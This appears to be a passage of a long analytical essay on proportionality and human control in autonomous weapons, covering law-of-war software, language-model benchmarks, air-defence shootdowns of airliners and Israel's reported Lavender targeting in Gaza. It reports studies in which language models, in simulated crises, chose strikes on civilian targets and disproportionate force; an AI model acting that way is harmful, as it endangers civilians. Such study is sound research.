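In many of the strikes Khan examined, civilians entered the target area after the aircraft had fired, so there is a real need for weapons that can respond to them in flight. A person may have only seconds to notice them and act. To do better, a machine would have to detect people in the last seconds of flight, through dust, roofs or cloud, while the weapon could still turn. Khan's cases do not show how often this would have been possible.

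This kind of autonomy could increase human control, as better automation in a car can. But the weapon can safely be left to choose the corner only after someone has decided that the attack is justified. If an attack on either corner would kill far too many people, a weapon that picks the better one will still carry out a disproportionate attack.

### Splitting the judgement between people and machines

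Zając accepts that software without human-level understanding cannot judge whether harm is excessive, and asks whether people could make that judgement for it in advance. He divides proportionality into three tasks that different people can do at different times: estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. The first is mostly a matter of physics, and a machine could do it well. Commanders could complete the other tasks hours or even days ahead, as long as the target's value stays stable.

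For a strike on a particular target, a commander would set the greatest acceptable harm, and the weapon would attack only if its own estimate of the harm was lower. In a long war of attrition, commanders could instead attach a "price tag" to each type of equipment, such as the number of civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a tank. Zając notes that soldiers in such a war rarely know how one tank affects the whole campaign. They attack it because it threatens them, or because the side that loses fewer tanks will eventually win. The value of such targets may be stable enough to fix in advance.

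The radar truck is hard to assign a fixed value, since its value depended on a raid that the air force cancelled within two hours. Zając recognises that a weapon out of contact may act on outdated instructions, but argues that this is no worse than a pilot or a submarine crew doing the same. That seems right about blame, but it does not make the patients any safer, and an army that can launch many more autonomous weapons than crewed aircraft may end up with many more weapons acting on outdated instructions.

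Tables like Arkin's do not settle what "excessive" means. Zając observes that they only move the vagueness into their categories, so people who disagreed about whether harm was excessive can now disagree about whether it is "medium". Training a machine on human examples would not clearly help either, since he doubts that lawyers and ethicists could yet assemble a good enough collection of correctly decided cases.

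### Writing the law of war into software

A group of researchers in the Netherlands has developed more detailed designs. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose combining data-driven methods with explicit legal knowledge. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) adds a formal model and an experimental test of software that controls a device's compliance with the law. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), Zurek, Kwik and van Engers set out the legal tests and variables that a hypothetical targeting system would need. Zurek and colleagues leave it to military judgement whether to delegate a task to a device. In their view, commanders who do delegate remain responsible for knowing how reliable the device is, predicting roughly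 how it will behave and keeping it controllable.

Engineers can also verify such software with model checking. They build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, then check whether any possible action would break a rule. According to the 2020 survey, researchers have used it to verify that an autonomous aircraft chooses plans that violate as few ethical rules as possible. For the governor, model checking could show that the drone never attacks when its estimate exceeds the limit, but not that the estimate is accurate or the limit acceptable.

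*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI agent, including autonomous weapons, under the name of a legally responsible person or organisation. As the agent acts, software would check its actions against machine-readable legal documents, which in defence could include the mission plan. The responsible person could also revoke the agent's authority, which is what the commander needed to do when the air force called off the raid. The paper lists empirical validation among the open questions. Work on encoding the law of war still consists largely of designs and formal models, with little evidence about how they would perform in a real weapon.

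### Testing language models on the law of war

A language model that can read orders and intelligence reports might supply some of the inputs that Arkin's governor lacked. It might detect, for example, that a message about fog meant there was no longer a reason for an attack. Researchers have begun to test such models on the law of war, but few tests cover the proportionality judgement itself.

Refusing a plainly unlawful request is the easiest task. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an experiment with eight models and 322 prompts that asked for violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and the best refused more than 98%. Since the violations were obvious, the experiment could not show how the models would treat an attack whose lawfulness depended on the number of people nearby.

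Models also do fairly well on tests of the rules. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military rules. The best models averaged 95.4% and the weakest 81.1%, while guessing among the three options would score about 33%. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can therefore answer correctly by restating the rule, without determining whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Johns and colleagues found the models less reliable on questions that required weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty.

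Models that can state the rules may still choose unlawful actions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, each with six invented countries controlled by the same model. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 30 actions ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Gemini 2.5 attacked at least one purely civilian target in about a sixth of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Llama 3.1 in about two-thirds.

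Drinkall also assigned a number of expected deaths to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models chose was 16.5 in the early turns and rose to 27.7 in the late ones. These figures measure expected harm, but they can't show whether it was excessive without a measure of military advantage. Attacking a hospital or a refugee camp would also violate the principle of distinction, however few people died.

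Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to testing proportionality. They asked nine models to write plans of action for 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law 92% of the time when a legal constraint applied. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied 31% of the time. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, accounting for 38% of the total. Asking five of the models to reason explicitly before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

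The small models' poor results matter for weapons without a radio link, which would have to carry their own software. Li and colleagues compressed three such models to make them faster. Compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and a decision still took 17 to 20 seconds on average.

To score the answers, three experts in military law turned each legal principle into a checklist. The one for proportionality compared the expected advantage with the expected harm, using earlier cases. Three of the nine tested models then used the checklists to score all the answers, including their own. In a trial on 27 scenarios, five of the models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average when they used the checklists. Without them, average agreement fell to 71.1%, and the rate at which the models condemned lawful decisions rose from 6.2% to 20%. The trial was small, but it fits the dispute over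 the governor, because the models were better at applying a standard that people had spelled out than at supplying one. A different group of experts might have written different checklists.

These tests all predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. None included consistency checks that work without an agreed limit on deaths, such as varying a target's value and the expected deaths separately to see whether a model's verdict changes as the proportionality rule requires.

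Li and colleagues tested what happens when reports conflict, as they would if the scout in the village described an empty clinic and someone else then described a queue of patients. When they replaced 40% of the tactical information with contradictory reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing the same share of information instead lowered the score only to 0.74. When two reports conflicted, the models tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the other.

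## Air-defence systems that fire faster than people can decide

Many of the short-range guns and missiles that protect ships and bases can detect a target and fire at it in about six seconds, much faster than the small language models Li and colleagues tested could reach a decision. Armed forces have used such systems since around 1980, so if any autonomous weapon already responds to the reason to avoid civilian harm, it may be one of these.

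*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states had operated, and cited a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that 89 states have such a system. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed in the 1970s to destroy missiles just before they reach a ship. Goalkeeper is a similar, Dutch-designed gun. C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) protects bases on land. Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles much further away, and Aegis connects the radar, computers and weapons of a whole warship.

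### What the radar measures and what the crew does

A radar measures an object's position, speed and course, and the strength of the echo roughly indicates its size. A separate device sends a coded radio signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically if their equipment works. The computer then compares the measurements with profiles of known threats. Something small, fast and low that is heading straight for the ship fits the profile of an anti-ship missile. If several objects fit, the computer ranks them and calculates where to intercept each one.

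These measurements are proxies for a threat, and a radar cannot count the civilians in an aircraft or on the ground below it. Engineers also have to make each profile wide enough to include a missile that flies slightly slower than expected, but narrow enough to exclude friendly aircraft.

The crew can usually choose between two modes. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria while the crew watches and can stop it. Bode and Watts point out that this difference can disappear in practice, because with only seconds left before impact, an operator who must approve a launch has little more influence than one who may veto it.

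### Zones, modes and self-destructing rounds

Radar cannot detect the reason to spare civilians, so people have to account for it in other ways. At sea, they can do much of this by choosing where to operate the system. Rounds that miss usually fall into the water, and a captain can often keep away from ferry routes and air corridors.

A base on land may have a town next to it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) summarises an expert meeting at which a speaker explained how C-RAM limits the risk to civilians and friendly aircraft. The system constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and its computer uses them to calculate the "engagement zones" in which it may fire. The commander decides when to switch the system on, supervises it and can switch it off at any time. Rounds that miss destroy themselves, which reduces the danger to people nearby.

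The engagement zones track the distal reason to some extent, because they change when the flight paths change. But they protect an aircraft only if it follows a flight path in the data. A light aircraft that has strayed off course depends on the other checks, such as the threat profiles and the crew.

The self-destructing round is an example of a reason built into hardware. Someone foresaw that people would be living under the line of fire and built a precaution into the ammunition, much as traffic planners build their intentions into a red light. The round doesn't need to detect civilians, because bursting in the air is the right thing to do over both an empty field and a market. Designers can therefore sometimes serve a distal reason without any sensing, if one action is right whatever the facts are. This doesn't work for the decision to fire, which depends on what the target is. If the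 target is an airliner, a round that destroys itself only after a miss does nothing to prevent a hit.

Proportionality is also unusually easy to judge for C-RAM. Zając's condition for judging it in advance was that the target's value stays stable, and the value of stopping a mortar shell about to hit a barracks changes little from night to night. If the expected harm to civilians is very low, a commander can reasonably conclude when switching the system on that no interception is likely to be disproportionate.

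Participants at the ICRC meeting asked whether such systems gave people enough time to intervene and let them assess the risk to civilians. A speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods and that nobody had reported any collateral damage in 11 years. That record is encouraging, but neither point fully answers their questions. A system may have a clean record because it distinguishes civilians from threats well, or because few civilians came near its line of fire.

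### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Another battery locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired at the battery. Two of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged during the campaign were friendly aircraft.

Bode and Watts collected the official findings. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent a friend-or-foe signal, received no answer and launched. The British board of inquiry criticised the classification criteria for covering the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. It also listed the crew's training, the battery's operation on its own, and the state of the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment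 among the factors.

A US Defense Science Board task force found that the operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Friend-or-foe identification had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it.

The threat profiles, the friend-or-foe signal and the missile crew were all supposed to protect the Tornado, but the crew's judgement depended heavily on the other two. The crew saw a symbol on a screen, got no reply to their signal and had one minute to think, so they had little independent evidence that the software was wrong.

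John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for many years, traced part of the problem to the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army became so confident in the automatic mode that it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. The officer who made the decision about the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Supervising automation is also hard because operators have almost nothing to do for hours, so their attention drifts, and then they may have seconds to notice a mistake by software they barely understand.

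It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met. People in the Army knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but they expected a technical fix soon and did not properly explain the problem to the crews. The soldiers who had to answer for the launch were therefore not the people who understood the system's weaknesses.

After the shootings, Patriot crews had to get specific permission to fire from Air Force controllers, who had a wider view of the airspace. According to Hawley, the requirement also "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask first.

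### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

People made the decisive mistake when an American cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had watched the jet for an hour, but the captain had decided not to engage it. After the attack, the United States gave its captains in the region much more freedom to fire.

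On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew of the Vincennes mistook it for an F-14 fighter. They sent warnings and interpreted its silence as hostile, although its pilots were probably not listening on those channels. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar, and all 290 people on board died.

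The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had "performed as designed". The system could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to judge that. It showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that the airliner was descending, and the officer in charge of air defence did not check. Aegis had also automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this, and the change of numbers may explain the wrong report. The investigators thought that stress had probably played a significant part.

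The Vincennes fired at an airliner as it would have at an F-14, so the whole system failed the tracking condition, even though the ship's own display contained evidence that could have distinguished the two. The USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, received the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the disaster to commanders overloaded with information, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it by combining the data for them. Bode and Watts put more weight on the complexity of the system the crew had to operate. These explanations are compatible, since a computer that displayed "this aircraft is climbing" would have reduced both the load and the complexity. The Navy changed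 the Aegis displays after seven years of research.

### Two more airliners

On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon, and a joint investigation traced the launcher to Russia, which denies involvement. Bode and Watts think the launch vehicle was probably operating alone, without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it, and that its crew had no connection to civilian air traffic control. Forces in the region had shot down more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft in the previous four weeks, but Ukraine had left the airspace open to airliners.

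On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on the highest alert. According to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, tried to ask for authorisation and could not get through. They had about ten seconds to decide. The aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor suggested an airliner. It is not clear whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode.

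Like the drone over the clinic, both crews seem to have lacked information that existed elsewhere. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers however badly the crews performed.

### Have these systems lowered the standard of human control?

States can change what counts as an acceptable use of force without writing a treaty. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, argue that military practice creates norms, or shared ideas about what is appropriate. They think, for example, that armed drones made targeted killing seem more acceptable to some governments.

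Bode and Watts apply this idea to air defence. Over several decades, each upgrade automated a few more tasks, until operators who had once aimed the weapon were mostly monitoring it. When something went wrong, officials tended to blame human error and keep the technology. States came to accept a few seconds to veto a shot as adequate control, although nobody had openly debated or agreed to that standard. Bode and Watts fear that diplomats will now apply it to new weapons.

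Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, stated in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control, because they operate within tight limits, fire at munitions instead of people and let a human override them. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley thinks that in practice it can mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls.

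Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that, when a system is used, its operators understand how it selects targets, know enough about the situation, and can question its choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count control exercised from further away. On their view, a commander who sets C-RAM's zones well may have meaningful control over an interception that no operator has time to consider.

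CNAS considers these air-defence systems an accepted and lawful use of autonomy. It says the United States has used weapons with some autonomous functions for eight decades, starting with a homing torpedo in 1943, and that they are effective, reliable and safe as part of attacks that people start. Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. As an example of American restraint, CNAS cites a small missile that could search 62 square miles for rocket launchers. The Department of Defense tested it successfully but never fielded it because it might hit the wrong target.

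Neither side provides the figures needed to settle the matter. Bode and Watts chose incidents in which the systems had failed, so their cases show how control breaks down but not how often. The long record CNAS cites covers very different weapons, and the Patriot's failures in 2003 make it hard to call the whole category safe. The lowered-standard argument fits the Patriot well but the Vincennes less well, because the ship's captain had some minutes to decide and the display was correct.

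Allowing more time for human judgement also carries risks. The captain of the Stark had an hour to decide, held fire, and lost 37 sailors. When a missile leaves only six seconds to respond, a crew that insists on examining each target may not get to fire. This is a strong reason to allow an automatic mode, but it doesn't justify leaving that mode on when airliners are near or staffing it with people who have barely learned how it works.

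### Is the machine's risk morally acceptable?

If nobody has time to judge each shot, we could instead assess how much danger the whole system poses. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, propose that engineers should build autonomous machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable. They say a machine whose risk is higher than this has a "control gap". Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the term differently, for a plan that neither the driver nor the car was carrying out.

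Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define the gap as a shortfall between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it should "have or emulate". Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A gun has no such ability, but its designers can make it behave in some respects as if it did. To explain which risks are acceptable, they compare a drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun was in her eyes. The drunk driver imposed an excessive risk on others, while the sober driver was not negligent, so her accident, however terrible, falls within the risks we accept. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that we may reasonably demand more of machines than of people.

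Their proposal is partly a reply to the worry that autonomous machines create "responsibility gaps", in which somebody ought to be blamed but nobody can be. They consider this idea incoherent because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can only be a reason to do something that is possible. So either the harm was a blameless accident, or someone further back is to blame, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. In the Patriot case, this shifts attention from the young lieutenant to whoever left the friend-or-foe problem unsolved after so many exercises. Veluwenkamp has since taken a milder position. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept into two more precise ones instead of abandoning it.

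Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two ways to close a control gap. One is to give the machine, or the machine together with its operators, more moral control. The other is to reduce the danger so that less moral control is needed. Engineers can add safety barriers, and regulators can restrict where the machine operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Applying this to air defence is an inference, but it fits well. The self-destructing round is a barrier that limits the harm from a miss, and keeping a ship away from air corridors reduces the chance of a fatal mistake.

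Because danger depends on the surroundings as well as the machine, a system can pass this test without tracking the distal reason at all. Suppose that

*D* = *a* × *f* × *n*

where *D* is the expected number of airline passengers killed per year, *a* is the number of airliners that come within range while the system is in automatic mode, *f* is the chance that it shoots one down, and *n* is the number of people on board. Tracking mainly concerns *f*, because a system that distinguishes airliners from missiles will have a low *f*. The acceptable-risk test concerns *D*.

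A system that is much better at telling civilians from threats can still be far more dangerous if more civilians come within its range, as an invented example shows. A crude gun on a ship in a remote ocean would shoot down every airliner within range, so *f* = 1, but the chance of an airliner coming that close is one in a million per year. If each airliner carries 200 people, *D* is 0.0002. A much better system next to a busy airport mistakes only one airliner in 10,000 for a threat, but 1,000 airliners come within range each year, so *D* is 20, which is 100,000 times as high.

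Defenders of the gun could reply that the whole system still tracks the reason if the captain uses automatic mode only because the sea is empty, and would switch it off near an air route. That may be true of a careful captain, but another might leave the gun on automatic out of habit and never think about airliners. The risk would be just as low while the ship stayed in remote ocean, but the second captain's gun would still be on automatic when the ship reached a busy strait. Anyone who relies on the acceptable-risk test therefore has to repeat it whenever the surroundings change. Aegis's long-range radar was supposed to give its crew more time to think, but the Vincennes lost much of that advantage by operating close to an airfield.

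Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which brings back part of the problem with proportionality. A navy that expects a missile attack may accept more risk to airliners than it would in peacetime, and experts could disagree about how much more. The acceptable risk also depends on the available alternatives. On the night when Iran's crews were waiting for cruise missiles, even a small risk to airliners would have been hard to justify, because the authorities could have grounded flights for a few hours.

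## Target recommendation and civilian casualty limits in Gaza

Air-defence crews have only seconds to decide because a missile is already on its way. During the war in Gaza, Israeli officers also approved strikes within seconds, but they hurried because there were so many targets, many of them men at home with their families. The bombing followed an attack on 7 October 2023 led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, in which attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted around 250. Numbers represented the distal reason to keep civilian harm in proportion, and the officers approving strikes compared an estimate of the civilians in a house with a limit on how many they could kill.

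Much of the public evidence comes from two investigations. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of what they said.

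### Recommending a target

The Gospel recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender, according to Abraham's sources, recommends people. A different program estimates how many civilians a strike would kill.

The military describes both in IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. It says the Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) combines data from several sources and suggests objects that an analyst should investigate for links to an armed group. Intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, from November 2023, said the Gospel could generate targets almost automatically and far faster than before.

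Accounts of Lavender differ more. According to Abraham, engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looked for similar features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose a threshold, and anyone rated above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had 37,000 names.

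The IDF call Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and deny that it is a list of people soldiers may attack. Kingsley's sources also described a database, containing the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. But Abraham obtained slides from a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre presented a tool that rated people by their similarity to known militants. The speaker said his team set the threshold and people made the final decisions. Such a tool therefore seems to have existed, whether or not the army used it as Abraham's sources say.

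Those sources also said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were not affiliated with Hamas.

The true number could be higher. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days with too few targets, and that the software began to mark police and civil defence workers under a broader definition of "Hamas operative". The 90% also measures affiliation rather than fighting. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included civil defence workers. If so, the software used a pattern of communication as a proxy for being a fighter, much as the image classifier used snow as a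 proxy for a wolf.

The IDF reply that an analyst must independently examine every suggested target and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A commander then decides whether to attack.

### Ten residents, half the neighbourhood gone

According to Abraham's sources, other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The officer then needed to know who else was in the house.

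In earlier wars, intelligence staff had spent a long time finding this out. Abraham reports that after 7 October the army largely replaced their checks with an automatic calculation, and 17 soldiers and officials described the same method to Kingsley. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents had left. Officers then assumed that the residents of any particular house had left at the same rate:

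*E* = *R*(1 − *d*)

Here *R* is the usual number of residents, *d* is the share of the neighbourhood's people who have left, and *E* is the estimated number still in the house. If a house usually has ten residents and half the neighbourhood has left, the estimate is five, whether the house is empty because the family has fled or thirty displaced people are sleeping there.

The estimate falls when phones leave the neighbourhood, but it hardly responds to how many people are in the house. Gaza's 620 sectors average about 3,700 people each. If thirty people moved into the house from a neighbouring street in the same sector, the estimate would not change. If they came from another sector and brought their phones, the estimated share of residents who had stayed would rise by less than one percentage point, and the estimate for the house would rise by about 0.08 of a person.

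An average that is correct for a neighbourhood can be badly wrong for individual houses. In a neighbourhood of ten houses with ten residents each, half of the hundred people might leave and the other fifty crowd into the house that seems safest. The formula would estimate five people in every house, when nine are empty and one holds fifty. With a limit of 20, an officer could approve a strike on any of them, including the occupied one.

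The army attacked houses where it believed a wanted man was at home, so it was more likely to pick the crowded house than one of the nine empty ones. Estimates for the houses it attacked would therefore tend to be too low, even if the neighbourhood averages were perfect.

The averages were imperfect because phones disconnect when the electricity or the network fails, which makes a neighbourhood look emptier than it is. On 16 November 2023, Israel hit a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City in what it said was an attempt to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Most of the neighbourhood's residents had left, and phone reception had failed across Gaza several hours before the strike. If the military thought that 80% of the residents were gone, the formula would have estimated that 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 people were in the house. Two surviving brothers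 told Kingsley's team that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died.

Kingsley does not report the figure officers used for this house, or whether they relied on the formula there. For some targets they used much better methods. They listened to nearby conversations through a hacked phone, or traced the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. But they often lacked time for this when the target was a low-ranking militant.

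The IDF say they estimate civilian harm from all reasonably available information, but their statement to the Times did not address questions about the formula. There is some evidence for the formula besides anonymous testimony. An Israeli brigadier general told the Times in October 2023 that the phone-monitoring system was not "100 percent perfect" but provided the information needed for a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, from September 2024, reports that the military put related data online, apparently by mistake. The data seemed to come from systems for monitoring the evacuation and projecting civilian harm by area.

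### How many deaths an officer could approve

The Israeli military uses four levels of risk to civilians. Level Zero permits no risk, Level One permits up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to ten, and Level Three up to 20. According to Kingsley, an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October made Level Three the standard and let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters under that limit.

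| Period or target | Reported limit on civilian deaths per strike | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 October 2023 | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October | 20, including for the lowest-ranking fighters | Kingsley |
| First weeks, junior fighters | 15 or 20, at one point 5 | Abraham |
| From 5 November, low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat | 10 without special permission | Kingsley |
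| A few senior commanders | More than 100 | Both |

Abraham's sources disagreed about the exact numbers, but both investigations report a limit of 20. The military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October. It said it still followed the law, and that the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians affected how the rules applied. A senior officer said the leadership had believed Israel's existence was in danger.

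The sources and the IDF contradict each other most directly about how officers used the limits. According to Abraham, the army applied the same number to every suspected junior militant, whatever his rank or importance, and nobody weighed the advantage of killing him against the harm to civilians. The IDF say their procedures require an individual assessment for every strike and forbid approval by category. Part of the contradiction may arise because the IDF are mostly describing their rules, while the officers are describing what they did. But the officers also said the fixed limits were official policy, so this doesn't explain all of it.

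If the officers are right, the army used something like the table in Arkin's governor, with a limit on civilian deaths for each class of target. One officer recalled calculating "how many for a brigade commander, how many for a battalion commander". Experts disagree so widely about acceptable numbers that no one can derive a limit of 20 from the law, or show that 20 is too many for every possible target. Using one limit for all junior fighters is easier to criticise, because their military importance varied.

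The army was sometimes willing to accept 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter, but its choice of bombs suggests that it expected little advantage from some of these attacks. Three sources told Abraham that it killed junior fighters only with unguided bombs, because it didn't want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people. Another possible reason is that, as Kingsley found, the air force was running low by November on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. The IDF says that the rules of war always governed its choice of munitions.

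### Twenty seconds to approve a target

B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked and approved dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, usually by listening to the target's voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The estimate of civilian harm was a separate step.

B. said a common error was that a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. The relative's voice would also be male, so the check could not reveal the mistake. B.'s approval fails the "if it were otherwise" test, because he would still have approved the target if the man on the phone had been a civilian. Although B. was in the loop, his approval depended on the speaker's sex and not on whether the speaker was a fighter. He said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

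Practice varied between units. Some officers told Kingsley's team that they confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three others said that in their units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

B. also defended the software. Everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This resembles Arkin's argument that machines may behave better than frightened or angry soldiers. The argument has some force as long as people examine the mechanism's results. If officers adopt the results without reading them, the soldiers' anger can still influence the outcome, because people set the threshold and the limit.

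Another source argued that nobody has time in war to investigate every junior fighter, but the time available for each one depends partly on how many people the army decides to attack. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. Checking them for an hour each takes 37,000 hours, which a hundred officers working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. The army could also have attacked fewer people, but B. said that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and five officers told Kingsley's team that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number each day.

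Officers had too little time to examine a target, and the bombing often came too long after the last check. One source told Abraham about a man who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., but by then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Another strike, aimed at a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, came seven hours after the last check. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

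Such gaps affect both sides of the proportionality comparison. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Lavender has marked a real fighter and a hypothetical 70% chance that he is still at home. The chance that the bomb kills a fighter is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If certain success would justify at most ten civilian deaths, this attack would justify at most about six. A fixed limit of 20 civilian deaths takes neither chance into account.

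### A bad estimate, a high limit or a hurried check

A strike can kill too many civilians because the estimate of civilian deaths is poor, because the limit is too high, or because nobody has time to check. Only the first is a failure of sensing. In the hypothetical cases below, the target is a junior fighter whose death would justify at most five civilian deaths, and officers approve the strike if the estimate does not exceed the limit.

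| What goes wrong | Civilians in the house | Estimate | Limit | What would prevent the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate | 30 | 5 | 5 | A better count |
| Permissive limit | 15 | 15 | 20 | A lower limit |
| Too little time | 12 | 5 | 5 | Time to play a recording in which a second family is talking |

In the second case the count is correct, so a perfect sensor would change nothing. In the third, a microphone has already picked up the second family, but nobody has listened to the recording. More sensors might make this worse by adding recordings that the same officers would not listen to.

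The strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, show how much can depend on policy. Before the 2014 strike, the Israeli military phoned his neighbours to warn them and then dropped a small projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. After 7 October 2023, warnings became optional and officers rarely gave them. On 10 October, a jet bombed his siblings' house without warning while he was visiting. According to his brother, the bomb killed him and 20 members of his extended family. Israel was hardly worse at locating people than it had been nine years earlier, but it had become willing to accept more civilian deaths and was no longer willing to accept the risk that a warning would let the target escape.

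Some testimony suggests that officers knew who was inside the buildings they cleared for bombing. In *NAZA*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe interviews for their documentary of the same name, the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One intelligence officer told them of hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and gave clearance to bomb. "You understand that the objective is to destroy", he said. If this is accurate, the strikes went ahead even though the families had been detected.

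Accounts conflict on how often officers knew how many people were in a house. One source in *A mass assassination factory* said the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home", while a source in the 2024 investigation said the model "was not connected to reality". Both may be true of different strikes, because officers sometimes listened in on a house and sometimes only applied the formula. Better estimates would help only where officers did not already know the number, so their value depends on how common those strikes were.

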